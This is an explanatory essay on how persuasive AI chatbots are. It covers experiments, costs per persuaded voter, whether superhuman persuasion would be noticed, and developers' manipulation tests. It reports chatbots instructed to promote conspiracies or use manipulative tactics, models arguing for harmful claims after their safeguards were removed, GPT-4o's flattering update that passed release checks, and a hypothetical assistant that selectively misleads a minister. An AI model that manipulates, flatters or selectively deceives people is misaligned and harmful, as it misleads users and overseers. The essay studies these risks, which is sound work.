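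Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while the chatbot remained about as good at debunking. A newer model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy. We don't know how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them right after measuring them. That correction, which a real deceiver would not offer, left people 5.8 points less convinced than they had been at the start.

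### Acts that can't fade

Someone who wants a signature or a donation needs the new attitude to last only until the form is complete, so the petition experiments are more worrying than the decay of attitudes alone would suggest. Effects on attitudes did not predict signatures in those experiments, and the participants' own reports may help to explain why. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the more people said they had learned from a version of the chatbot, the more it changed attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies. The correlations between learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16, effectively no relationship.

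The first petition study also measured donations and effort. The chatbots led participants to give an average of 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and 12p more when the bonus was £2 or £4. Participants could also raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The chatbots added only 2.3 clicks, and this increase was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. An AI that can persuade people to sign a petition may therefore be much worse at getting them to do something tedious, although one clicking task is weak evidence.

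The chatbot's strategy made less difference to signing than one might expect. The best strategy, which let the model combine all the others, added 23.7 signatures per hundred people, and the worst added 16.2. A campaign that switched from the worst to the best would gain seven or eight signatures per hundred conversations, while one that kept the worst and held another hundred conversations would gain about sixteen. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all. One of them, Ben Tappin, makes the case more generally in a December 2025 preprint, *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*.

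### What it costs to start a conversation

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, makes this argument for a general audience in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). Simon says that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. The argument also applies to good uses, since a chatbot that can talk people out of conspiracy beliefs helps only the believers who agree to talk to it.

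Research on ordinary campaigns supports Simon's caution. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, calls and post, and concluded that the best estimate of its effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. Outside a survey, people skip the message, half listen to it, or hear the opposite soon afterwards. Long doorstep conversations are a partial exception. In other field experiments by the same researchers, they reduced prejudice for months. But canvassers have to find people who are at home and willing to talk, and a chatbot also needs people who are willing to talk to it.

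Chen and colleagues put a price on it. They estimated the cost per persuaded voter, which in their study means one extra supporter of the tuition policy about a month later:

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost of reaching one person} + \text{cost of running the chatbot}}{\text{share of people persuaded}}$$

They first bought adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added about $0.05, for a total of $3.68. In the tuition study, the effect about a month later was roughly five percentage points, so one conversation in twenty produced an extra supporter, at a cost of 20 × $3.68, or about $74. The other methods work the same way:

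| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an advert on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

Simon gives the published range as $48 to $75.

In the first row, nearly 99% of the money is spent on finding someone to talk to. Free computing would lower the cost per persuaded voter by only a dollar. A chatbot twice as persuasive would halve the cost to $37, and one that persuaded everyone it talked to would still cost $3.68 per voter. If people were already in the conversation, the only cost would be $0.05 of computing per conversation, and at today's five-point effect, each persuaded voter would cost one dollar.

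The chatbot's advantage over advertising is much less certain than it looks in the table. Chen and colleagues assumed that a real YouTube advert has 1% of the effect that a video has in a survey, where people must watch and pay attention. This was the lowest estimate from the twelve experts they asked. The median estimate, 14%, would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter. They assumed that chatbots keep their full survey effect, though they noticed that people who came from Meta engaged less than people on Prolific. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

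Which method is cheaper therefore depends mostly on two discounts that nobody has measured well. It depends less on how good the model is. In the Yale group's 2026 experiments, newer chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video on the same tuition question, and that gain is far too small to make up for a discount of that size.

It is also hard to get enough people to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering a dollar, 73 wrote at least two messages, fewer than one in a hundred. If the advert reached 130 million American adults and the rate held, it would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 extra supporters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active members in the United States, and conversations with all of them would produce 5,500 extra supporters. Either total could decide a close state election, but only if the new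 supporters lived in that state.

The prices come from the 2024 campaign and the months after it, so they may be a poor guide to the US midterms of November 2026. By then, the models had improved and more people were used to talking to them.

### People who already talk to chatbots

Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six of the main chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Anyone who can influence what those chatbots write can reach these users for almost nothing, without paying for adverts, so the one-dollar figure becomes the relevant one. The best reply to Simon's argument is therefore that attention is scarce, but some companies already have it.

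A chatbot that keeps raising tuition fees with someone who asked for a recipe may lose its user. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists, found that it persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. In the tuition study, though, Claude was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as an AI or as a human.

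Accounts differ on what participants in the election study expected. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) states that they knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the study's own supplement, the researchers told the American participants beforehand that the AI was neutral, and explained its real instructions afterwards. A chatbot that openly worked for a campaign might therefore have less effect than the one in the study.

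Repeated contact could make the effects larger than anything in these studies, each of which tested a single conversation. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation every five weeks, each one adds the same amount, and 57% of the total survives until the next. The effect just after each conversation would then level off at

$$\frac{1}{1-0.57} \approx 2.3$$

times the effect of a single one. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, the figure would be above nine, which is hard to believe, since people would run out of room to move and the chatbot would run out of new arguments.

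The assumption that each conversation adds the same amount could be wrong, since later conversations might add more or less than earlier ones. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and feel attached to them. But in the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank from question to question, so people may also learn when to ignore a chatbot as they become familiar with it.

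Each person in the election experiments heard from only one side. In a real campaign, both parties could run chatbots, which might cancel much of each other's effect on voters who hear from both. But someone who takes all their political questions to one trusted assistant may never use the other side's chatbot.

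## Whether superhuman persuasion would be a visible milestone

Several people forecast very persuasive AI years before anyone tested it against champion debaters. Some expected small, gradual gains, while others described abilities that sound impossible to miss.

### What forecasters expected

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, predicted that persuasion tools would improve slowly. He expected defences to improve too, so the balance would shift only a little in the persuaders' favour. Even so, he thought it would be a big deal if software made a political message spread 10% better or made requests 30% more likely to succeed.

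The arithmetic of how messages spread supports him. Suppose 1,000 people read a message and each passes it on to one other person, so every round adds 1,000 readers. If readers of a second version each pass it on to 1.1 people on average, the twentieth round adds 1,000 × 1.1²⁰, or about 6,700. After one round, the difference would be only 1,100 new readers against 1,000, and someone comparing the two versions might attribute it to chance.

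About a year later, Kokotajlo said he had around five years in mind and wasn't sure chatbots would ever become a big deal. His timing was about right, but the AI that beat the experts was a chatbot. He also described a "mundane" danger, in which AI doubled the effect of propaganda by the mid-2020s without any new kind of technology. In the expert contest, the AI moved people about one and a half times as far as elite debaters did, so a doubling was a reasonable guess. However, the contest measured the effect of conversations, while Kokotajlo meant everything people read and watch.

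In 2021, Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the evaluation organisation METR, proposed tests of AI persuasion that someone could in principle run. In her test for "highly competent" persuasion, people talk for as long as they like to an AI that appears on a screen as a charismatic figure. They know it may be lying and can show them faked videos. The AI passes if, for at least the next few days, about half of them trust it more than their other sources of information.

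Barnes had two tests for "moderately competent" persuasion. A companion chatbot passes if about half of its users have bonded with it after some months, and it influences their opinions, in whatever direction its controller chooses, about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. An assistant passes if it is so useful on questions people can check that about half of them trust it over their friends on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news.

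Barnes thought these abilities might arrive several years before AI that could plan over months. A persuasive conversation takes minutes or hours, the AI has skilled humans to imitate, and the other person's replies quickly show whether it is working. In a 2023 post that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, likewise expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and thought it might lead to "some very strange outcomes". If beating champion debaters in text chat is the standard, that order has held so far, since one of the models in the contest was ChatGPT-4o, which was nowhere near superhuman in general.

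### What a visible milestone would require

People would notice superhuman persuasion when it arrived if four things were true:

1. There is a definite line between human and superhuman persuasion.
2. Someone tests for it around the time a model crosses it.
3. Crossing it has effects that outside observers can see.
4. The evidence becomes public, and people believe it.

Chess met all these conditions. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a public match under agreed rules, and nobody disputed the score. Tests of persuasion depend heavily on the companies that build the models, and any effects would have to show up in measures such as polls and sales. Even before that, people may not agree on what counts as superhuman persuasion or believe that a model has achieved it.

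### Where the line is

AI models have become more persuasive gradually, and sometimes without a new product. The *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o, from 6 August 2024 and 27 March 2025, and found the later one 3.5 points more persuasive. That gain was larger than the 3.2 points expected from training a model with a hundred times more computation, but someone who watched only for newly named models would have missed it because both versions had the same name.

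Gradual improvement can still cross a definite line, but it makes the crossing hard to date. A gain of 3.5 points in under eight months is about 0.45 points a month. An experiment with 400 people per group has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, as in the bus fare example, so it could date a crossing only to within about six months either way. The expert contest had a margin of about 1.5 points, which would narrow that to about three months, assuming that improvement is steady and that someone runs the contest repeatedly.

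The choice of human comparison group makes a bigger difference. The table compares the scores of the two versions of GPT-4o in the *Levers* experiments with those of the humans in the expert contest. A positive number means the model scored higher.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | GPT-4o, August 2024 (8.6) | GPT-4o, March 2025 (11.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | +3.9 | +7.1 |
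| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | +1.7 | +4.9 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | +1.4 | +4.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | +0.3 | +3.5 |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 | −1.1 | +2.1 |

On these figures, the August version was already ahead of professional canvassers, level with elite debaters and slightly behind coached ones. The debaters reached the top line in the table after practising against the AI that had beaten them, so that line couldn't have existed before the AI did.

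Earlier studies used lower thresholds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the journal version of the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal details about its opponent was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the pairs that weren't tied, a clear win over ordinary people defending assigned positions. Observers could reasonably have announced a milestone then, and again after the quiz experiment and the expert contest. Several thresholds are defensible, so there are several possible dates, and none stands out as Deep Blue's victory did.

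The word "superhuman" can still be useful, because researchers can set the comparison in advance, and the expert contest came close to doing so. But someone has to choose the threshold and pay for the test, because no such test occurs in ordinary life.

### When a chatbot passed the debaters

The expert contest ran from 16 October 2025 to 13 May 2026, and the results appeared in June. The models might have surpassed the debaters well before the contest began, because some models were already old. OpenAI had launched the first version of GPT-4o in May 2024.

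The headline results average several models, so GPT-4o could have been less persuasive than they suggest. The timing of the studies makes this less likely. The follow-up survey in September 2026 came a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two studies, so the median conversation took place around November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 were not released to the public until early 2026. The AI persuaders in those studies were therefore probably the three older models, ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

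The AI's average effect in those two studies was 13.9 points. Suppose each of the three models held a third of the conversations, and ChatGPT-4o only tied with the coached debaters at 9.7. The other two would then have needed to average

$$\frac{3 \times 13.9 - 9.7}{2} = 16.0 \text{ points.}$$

That's possible but would be surprising. The AI's overall average fell to 12.9 when the researchers added the canvasser study, which probably used the newer models. ChatGPT-4o therefore probably beat the debaters too, though the model's own score, which the researchers estimated separately, is better evidence than this calculation.

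The *Levers* results suggest an earlier date. Both sets of experiments tested British adults on the same kind of 0 to 100 scale, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored higher in *Levers* than even the coached debaters did in the contest. The comparison is loose because *Levers* covered hundreds of issues, while the debaters chose the ten in the contest. The *Levers* scores also average over several persuasion strategies, while the contest's attitude studies used only the best one. With that strategy, even the August 2024 version might have matched the coached debaters.

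OpenAI's own tests from that period suggest the opposite. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's safety report on the model, found that GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, although they did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI also tested how the voice version affected the hypothetical party preferences of more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. Recorded clips of the AI had 78% of the effect of human clips, and conversations with it had 65% of the effect of human conversations. A week later, the AI's effect had almost disappeared.

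These results can all be correct, because party preference is harder to change than an opinion about an unfamiliar policy, and speech removes most of the AI's advantage in how much it can say in a given time. In the same year, GPT-4o could have matched champion debaters in typed arguments about policy and been a third less persuasive than a human in spoken conversations about parties.

If the March 2025 version was the first to surpass the debaters, the contest began nearly seven months later and the result was published after about 14 to 15 months. If the August 2024 version had already surpassed them, the delay until publication was about 22 months. If no model could surpass them until the contest began, the delay was about eight months. I put most weight on the estimate of 14 to 15 months because it requires neither an unusually good prompt in 2024 nor a sudden improvement in late 2025.

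The AI half of the comparison was public for most of that time. Hackenburg and colleagues released the *Levers* results in July 2025, including the score for the March version of GPT-4o. Nobody had a score for expert humans on a similar task until 11 months later. Recruiting champion debaters and professional canvassers is slow and expensive, so similar delays are likely whenever the comparison is with the best humans.

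### Barnes's tests today

Barnes's tests all differ from beating debaters. The contest's closest result to her test for highly competent persuasion is that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. That is near her threshold of half, but it concerns one opinion, whereas she asked whether people would trust the AI above everything else. Participants also had no warning that their partner might be lying, and the AI had no face, voice or fake videos. The contest gives no evidence that a stranger who had been warned would defer to the AI's judgement after a conversation.

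The companion test is harder to assess. Some people become attached to chatbots, but passing the test requires about half of those who try one to do so. It also requires a comparison with the influence of a charismatic partner, which nobody has measured well. Running the test would take months, and the developer might replace the model before the results were available, as OpenAI did with the August version of GPT-4o.

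Ordinary products come closest to the assistant test. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics. Many probably ask a chatbot things they would once have asked a friend. It is unknown whether half of them would believe the chatbot over the friend and let it choose their news. If that threshold is ever crossed, it will probably happen through many small changes of habit, with no particular conversation marking it.

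### Trust earned through useful work

The assistant test covers influence that may never look like persuasion. A minister might use an AI assistant to summarise documents, draft replies and advise on contracts. After a year of good advice, the assistant says that a certain official's forecasts are unreliable. The minister has no special reason to check this claim, and reads the same assistant's summaries of the documents that might contradict it. If the claim is false, the assistant has misled the minister with one sentence, which a stranger could not have done with an hour of brilliant argument.

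A good record is weaker protection than it seems. Suppose the minister begins with three possibilities in mind. The assistant may be unreliable and right 70% of the time, or reliable and honest and right 99% of the time. Or it may be just as reliable on ordinary questions but misleading on one subject that hasn't come up yet. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, gives these results after 20 correct answers to ordinary questions:

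| Possibility | Before | After 20 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 45% | 0.1% |
| Reliable and honest | 50% | 90.8% |
| Reliable, but misleading on one subject | 5% | 9.1% |

The correct answers rule out incompetence, but they don't show whether the assistant is honest or selectively misleading, since either kind would have given them. The minister is right to rely on the assistant more, even though the chance that it is selectively misleading has nearly doubled.

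One objection is that governments already face this problem. Technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and democracies have survived them. On this view, the danger is that officials defer to a competent adviser, and it is misleading to call that persuasion. The comparison is reassuring as long as politicians can follow the arguments and hear from advisers who disagree, but less so if one system advises many officials and filters what each of them reads. A rival AI might expose a false claim, but a minister would then have to decide which AI to believe.

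The dispute over what counts as persuasion affects whether the milestone would be visible. If deference doesn't count, tests of persuasion won't measure it. Persuasion through honest-seeming argument can also be missed. Kasparov knew that he had lost, but someone who changes their mind after a conversation usually thinks they have learned something and can give reasons for their new view.

### Whether people would resist

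Evolution gives a reason to doubt that AI persuasion can become very powerful. People would have left fewer descendants if strangers could easily talk them into acting against their own interests, so a short conversation shouldn't be enough to exploit most people. Persuading others has also mattered for survival and reproduction for far longer than mathematics has, so humans should be unusually hard to beat at it. If an AI overcame these defences, the results would be so strange that everyone would notice.

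Some of the evidence fits this argument. Chatbots barely moved Americans' preferences between Trump and Harris, and most of the AI's effect in the expert contest disappeared within ten months. But the argument mainly concerns short encounters with people the listener has no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably influence opinions much more. Until now their influence has been limited by how much time they have, but an AI can spend hours a day with each of millions of people.

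The signs that people use to judge each other also work badly on machines. When a person writes 600 words in reply to a question, the effort suggests that they care about the answer. A chatbot can write the same 600 words with almost no effort. Evolution also didn't prepare people to compete with a partner that can produce 37 factual claims in 15 minutes.

Another argument is that societies adapt. A computer can work normally until someone breaks into it, but people notice odd events, warn each other and push back. Those who want power also have rivals who watch them closely. But many people have taken over countries partly through their skill at winning followers. Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opportunity. An AI, or someone using one, could likewise wait for a crisis, and could try many approaches at once.

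Adaptation also depends on feedback. People learn to recognise a fraud because victims notice missing money and tell others, but someone who has changed their mind about the pension age has no such loss to point to. Kokotajlo added that persuasion tools could learn continuously from a whole population, while people would catch on slowly. Labelling text as AI-generated is an obvious defence, but it has not made the text less persuasive in the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

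The argument that people resist persuasion is strongest for a sudden takeover of their minds, which would also be the easiest change to see. It applies much less to moderate influence that builds up over months of useful conversation. If people are hard to exploit quickly, slow influence is more likely, and the milestone becomes harder to spot.

### Whether people would believe the evidence

Publishing a result doesn't make people agree that a milestone has passed. In *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone states flatly that leading AI models do not show superhuman persuasion. Someone asked in reply how, in that case, chatbots had induced a trance in another user. The discussion also includes an argument that AI will eventually be vastly superhuman at persuasion, because blackmail and bribery are its most effective forms and AI could find out each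 person's secrets and desires.

People who argue about whether superhuman persuasion has arrived often mean different things by it. Some use "superpersuasion" to mean ordinary talk with an almost magical power to convince, while others include deception, threats, hypnosis and even drugs. A lead of four to eight points over humans in a text chat would satisfy neither group, so both can accept the contest's results and still say that superhuman persuasion hasn't arrived. Defining "superhuman" only as having a larger effect than the best humans tested avoids this confusion, but makes the milestone sound much less dramatic.

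Those who accepted the results disagreed about whether they called for alarm. Techdirt pointed out that the AI won through the range of its knowledge and the speed at which it could present it. Since both are still improving, Techdirt expected models to become more persuasive. Stafford saw the AI's reliance on facts as a good sign about human reason.

Kokotajlo worried that persuasion tools would make societies worse at reasoning together, and therefore worse at noticing problems of every kind. Barnes thought there was probably a point of no return, after which whoever controlled the most persuasive systems could distort any attempt to check whether those systems were truthful. People who already relied on truthful assistants before then would have some protection. Nothing in the experiments suggests that this point has passed, and the effects of single conversations with today's chatbots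 are far too small and short-lived to bring it about.

For now, outsiders can check the most important result, how far the AI moved people, because Hackenburg and colleagues published the data and code needed to reproduce their figures. But nearly all of the conversations are unavailable to them, because the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the contest, doesn't allow researchers to share the full set of transcripts.

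## What developers' own tests can reveal

Developers are in the best position to notice when a model becomes unusually persuasive. They can test it before release, compare it with every earlier version and remove its tendency to refuse. Their findings depend on which tests they run, and outsiders learn the results only if the company publishes them.

### OpenAI's Reddit percentile

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in beta in 2023, graded models from low to critical on four dangers: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. In February 2025, the company repeated that it could continue developing only models that scored high or lower (OpenAI, 2025).

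One of its persuasion tests used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI described the method in its December 2024 safety report on o1, a model trained to reason before answering:

1. Collect persuasive replies that people had written on the forum.
2. Have the model write its own replies to the same posts.
3. Show human raters a post with one reply, and ask them to rate how persuasive the reply is from 1 to 5.
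4. Calculate the chance that a randomly chosen reply by the model has a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one.

OpenAI called this chance a percentile. GPT-4o and o1 scored roughly 80 to 90, and OpenAI described only scores above 95 as "clear superhuman performance". It rated o1 medium risk for persuasion.

A score of 85 doesn't mean that the model out-argued 85% of people, because the test compares single replies. It also doesn't show that anybody changed their mind, since the raters only judged how persuasive a reply seemed. If the ratings of human and AI replies are normally distributed with the same spread, the score is

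$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two average ratings, in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ converts a normal score into a probability. A percentile of 85 corresponds to a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations, and 95 to a gap of 2.3.

In the expert contest, the AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the bus fare example, that gap is 0.23 standard deviations, and the same formula puts the AI at only the 56th percentile. To reach the 95th, it would have to beat the debaters by about 47 points. People differ so much in how far they move that even a persuader who is reliably better on average often does worse in a single conversation. A developer who applied the 95th-percentile threshold to opinion changes would have missed that AI had overtaken the debaters.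 OpenAI applied it to ratings, but a high percentile for ratings doesn't show how many points a reply would move anyone's opinion.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion on 15 April 2025. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must have a plausible route to severe harm, the relevant ability must be measurable, and the harm must be large enough. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

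OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit the criteria but didn't say which ones it failed. It may well have failed the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable, because most effects on people's attitudes fade within months. It may also have failed the requirement about the scale of harm. A manipulated election could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but tracing that damage to a chatbot would be very hard.

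OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules about how its models are used. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, rules out using them to manipulate political views. Its policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and its staff investigate covert influence operations. OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and it supports technical standards and state laws for showing where online content came from.

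There is a good case for restricting how models are used to persuade rather than how persuasive they can be. The harm depends on who is using the model, for what purpose and on how many people, so a rule about use targets it more directly. The same ability can be used to mislead a voter or to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, and a developer could hardly remove it without making the model worse at explaining things. A model can refuse questions about growing a pathogen, but persuasion is part of ordinary conversation on every subject.

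But rules work only if the company catches people who break them, and they don't require anyone to measure how persuasive a model is. Under the framework, OpenAI publishes test results for each tracked category when it releases a major model. When it stopped tracking persuasion, it also dropped its commitment to publish persuasion results, which outsiders could have compared from model to model. For anyone trying to tell when models reach a persuasion milestone, losing those results may matter more than losing the safeguards.

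In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion had not even become a "research category", OpenAI's label for dangers that it is still learning to measure. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was treating the risks as mundane and reversible, but he didn't expect them to stay that way. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, suggesting in an interview with Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

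### Google's threshold and the study behind it

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Google does not quantify "substantially" and calls the level exploratory. It recommends less security for such a model than for one that could automate AI research, because it expects the harm to come slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

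The test comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health in each country. Participants gave an opinion or preference from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read one-sided information cards, and the rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to push them towards one option. The model was also told to use specific manipulative tactics in half of those conversations, and not to deceive or make things up in the other half.

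Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictional, which the researchers explained at the end.

| Subject | Decision | Gemini compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy | Both versions changed more opinions and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but not to donate |
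| Finance | Split an imaginary £1,000 (or local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one | Both versions changed more choices and got more people to stake a bonus on them |
| Health | Choose between two food supplements | The manipulative version reversed more preferences. The other was worse than the cards at strengthening them |

The model used manipulative tactics much more often when told to. In the policy conversations, another AI model searched each reply for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the prompt called for them and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the instruction usually made little difference to how many people changed their minds. People whose chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to be persuaded, while those whose chatbot maligned a group of people were more likely to be. These are correlations,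 and a chatbot may appeal to guilt because it is already failing to persuade someone.

The study can't show whether Gemini is more persuasive than a person, because it compared the model with cards. The cards were also meant to persuade, and Akbulut and colleagues think the health study's cards, which looked like reviews by other users, may have been unusually persuasive. Results also differed by country, most of all between India and the other two, so a test on British volunteers is a weak guide to the effect elsewhere.

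Google used a smaller version of this test when deciding whether to release Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that 421 of the 610 British participants talked to a chatbot and 189 saw cards. On most measures, the model beat the cards but did not beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results weren't close to the level that would trigger an alert. However, it used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, whether or not it was instructed to persuade.

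A finding of "no significant difference" offers little reassurance with groups of this size. Even if each model had talked to 421 people, a comparison of how many signed a petition could have a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points. If a new model got six more people in every hundred to sign than the old one did, the test would more likely than not still find no significant difference. Several such gains could add up to a large change that the developer would miss unless it also compared each new model with much older ones.

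### What other developers and the EU ask for

xAI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory also test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai laboratory, sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk. Anthropic published its persuasion study in 2024 as research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the equivalent of OpenAI's framework, had thresholds in 2025 for weapons and automated AI research but not for persuasion.

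The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, makes these differences matter less. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for harmful manipulation, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the evaluation organisation METR wrote for an imaginary developer, also includes manipulation among its four main risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code. OpenAI had just removed manipulation from its own framework, but by signing it agreed to assess that risk for European regulators. The full assessments go to the EU's AI Office and the public sees summaries at most, so regulators may learn of a very persuasive model well before the public does.

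### Whether a model will try

A model that could persuade people of almost anything might still refuse to try, so its ability and its propensity to persuade need separate tests. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of propensity built by the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers instruct a model to argue for a claim in conversation with a second model that plays the user, and a third model judges whether each message contains an attempt to persuade. The 600 claims range from harmless opinions about dessert to calls for serious crimes.

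The test counts a weak attempt at persuasion the same as a strong one. Kowal and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that even a low success rate matters when the subject is terrorism, and that no ethics board would let researchers measure how well a model recruits real people.

In tests from August 2025, every model argued for the harmless claims, and many also argued for the harmful ones. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught subjects. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the clearly harmful topics, but almost none after the researchers trained it on examples that undid its safeguards.

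The researchers told Google about the most extreme results, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 had a compliance rate more than 50 percentage points lower. The improvement didn't carry over to the next generation. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in February and found that the newest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly any request. Gemini 3 Pro had passed Google's manipulation test three months earlier. The two results are compatible because Google based its decision on how much the model influenced people, while FAR.AI measured what the model would agree to argue.

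The FAR.AI test also covers only persuasion that somebody asks for. Nobody asked GPT-4o to flatter people.

### Flattery that passed the tests

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, nine days after it dropped the persuasion category. The updated model praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

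This behaviour, usually called sycophancy, arose during post-training, in which OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

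The model then passed nearly every check before release:

- Automated tests of its behaviour looked generally good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery.

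OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured approval, and flattery produces approval. The old Reddit test would probably have missed it too, since it scored arguments against a stated opinion, and the flattering model agreed with people.

Users noticed within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes complaints that the model had become obsequious. By Sunday, OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

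OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to delay releases over such problems, even when the numbers look good. The quick withdrawal is encouraging, but it depended on the flattery being crude enough for people to find it ridiculous. A milder version, or one that nudged people towards a particular opinion, would have produced fewer complaints and perhaps just as many thumbs-up ratings.

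### What the tests miss

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), by Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute, ranks five testing methods from cheapest to most expensive: counting refusals, running conversations with simulated users, asking experts to attack the model, studying real chat logs, and running randomised trials with people. Developers mostly use the first two because they can repeat them often. But a simulated user has no opinion to change, and the simulation can alter how the model being tested behaves. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones.

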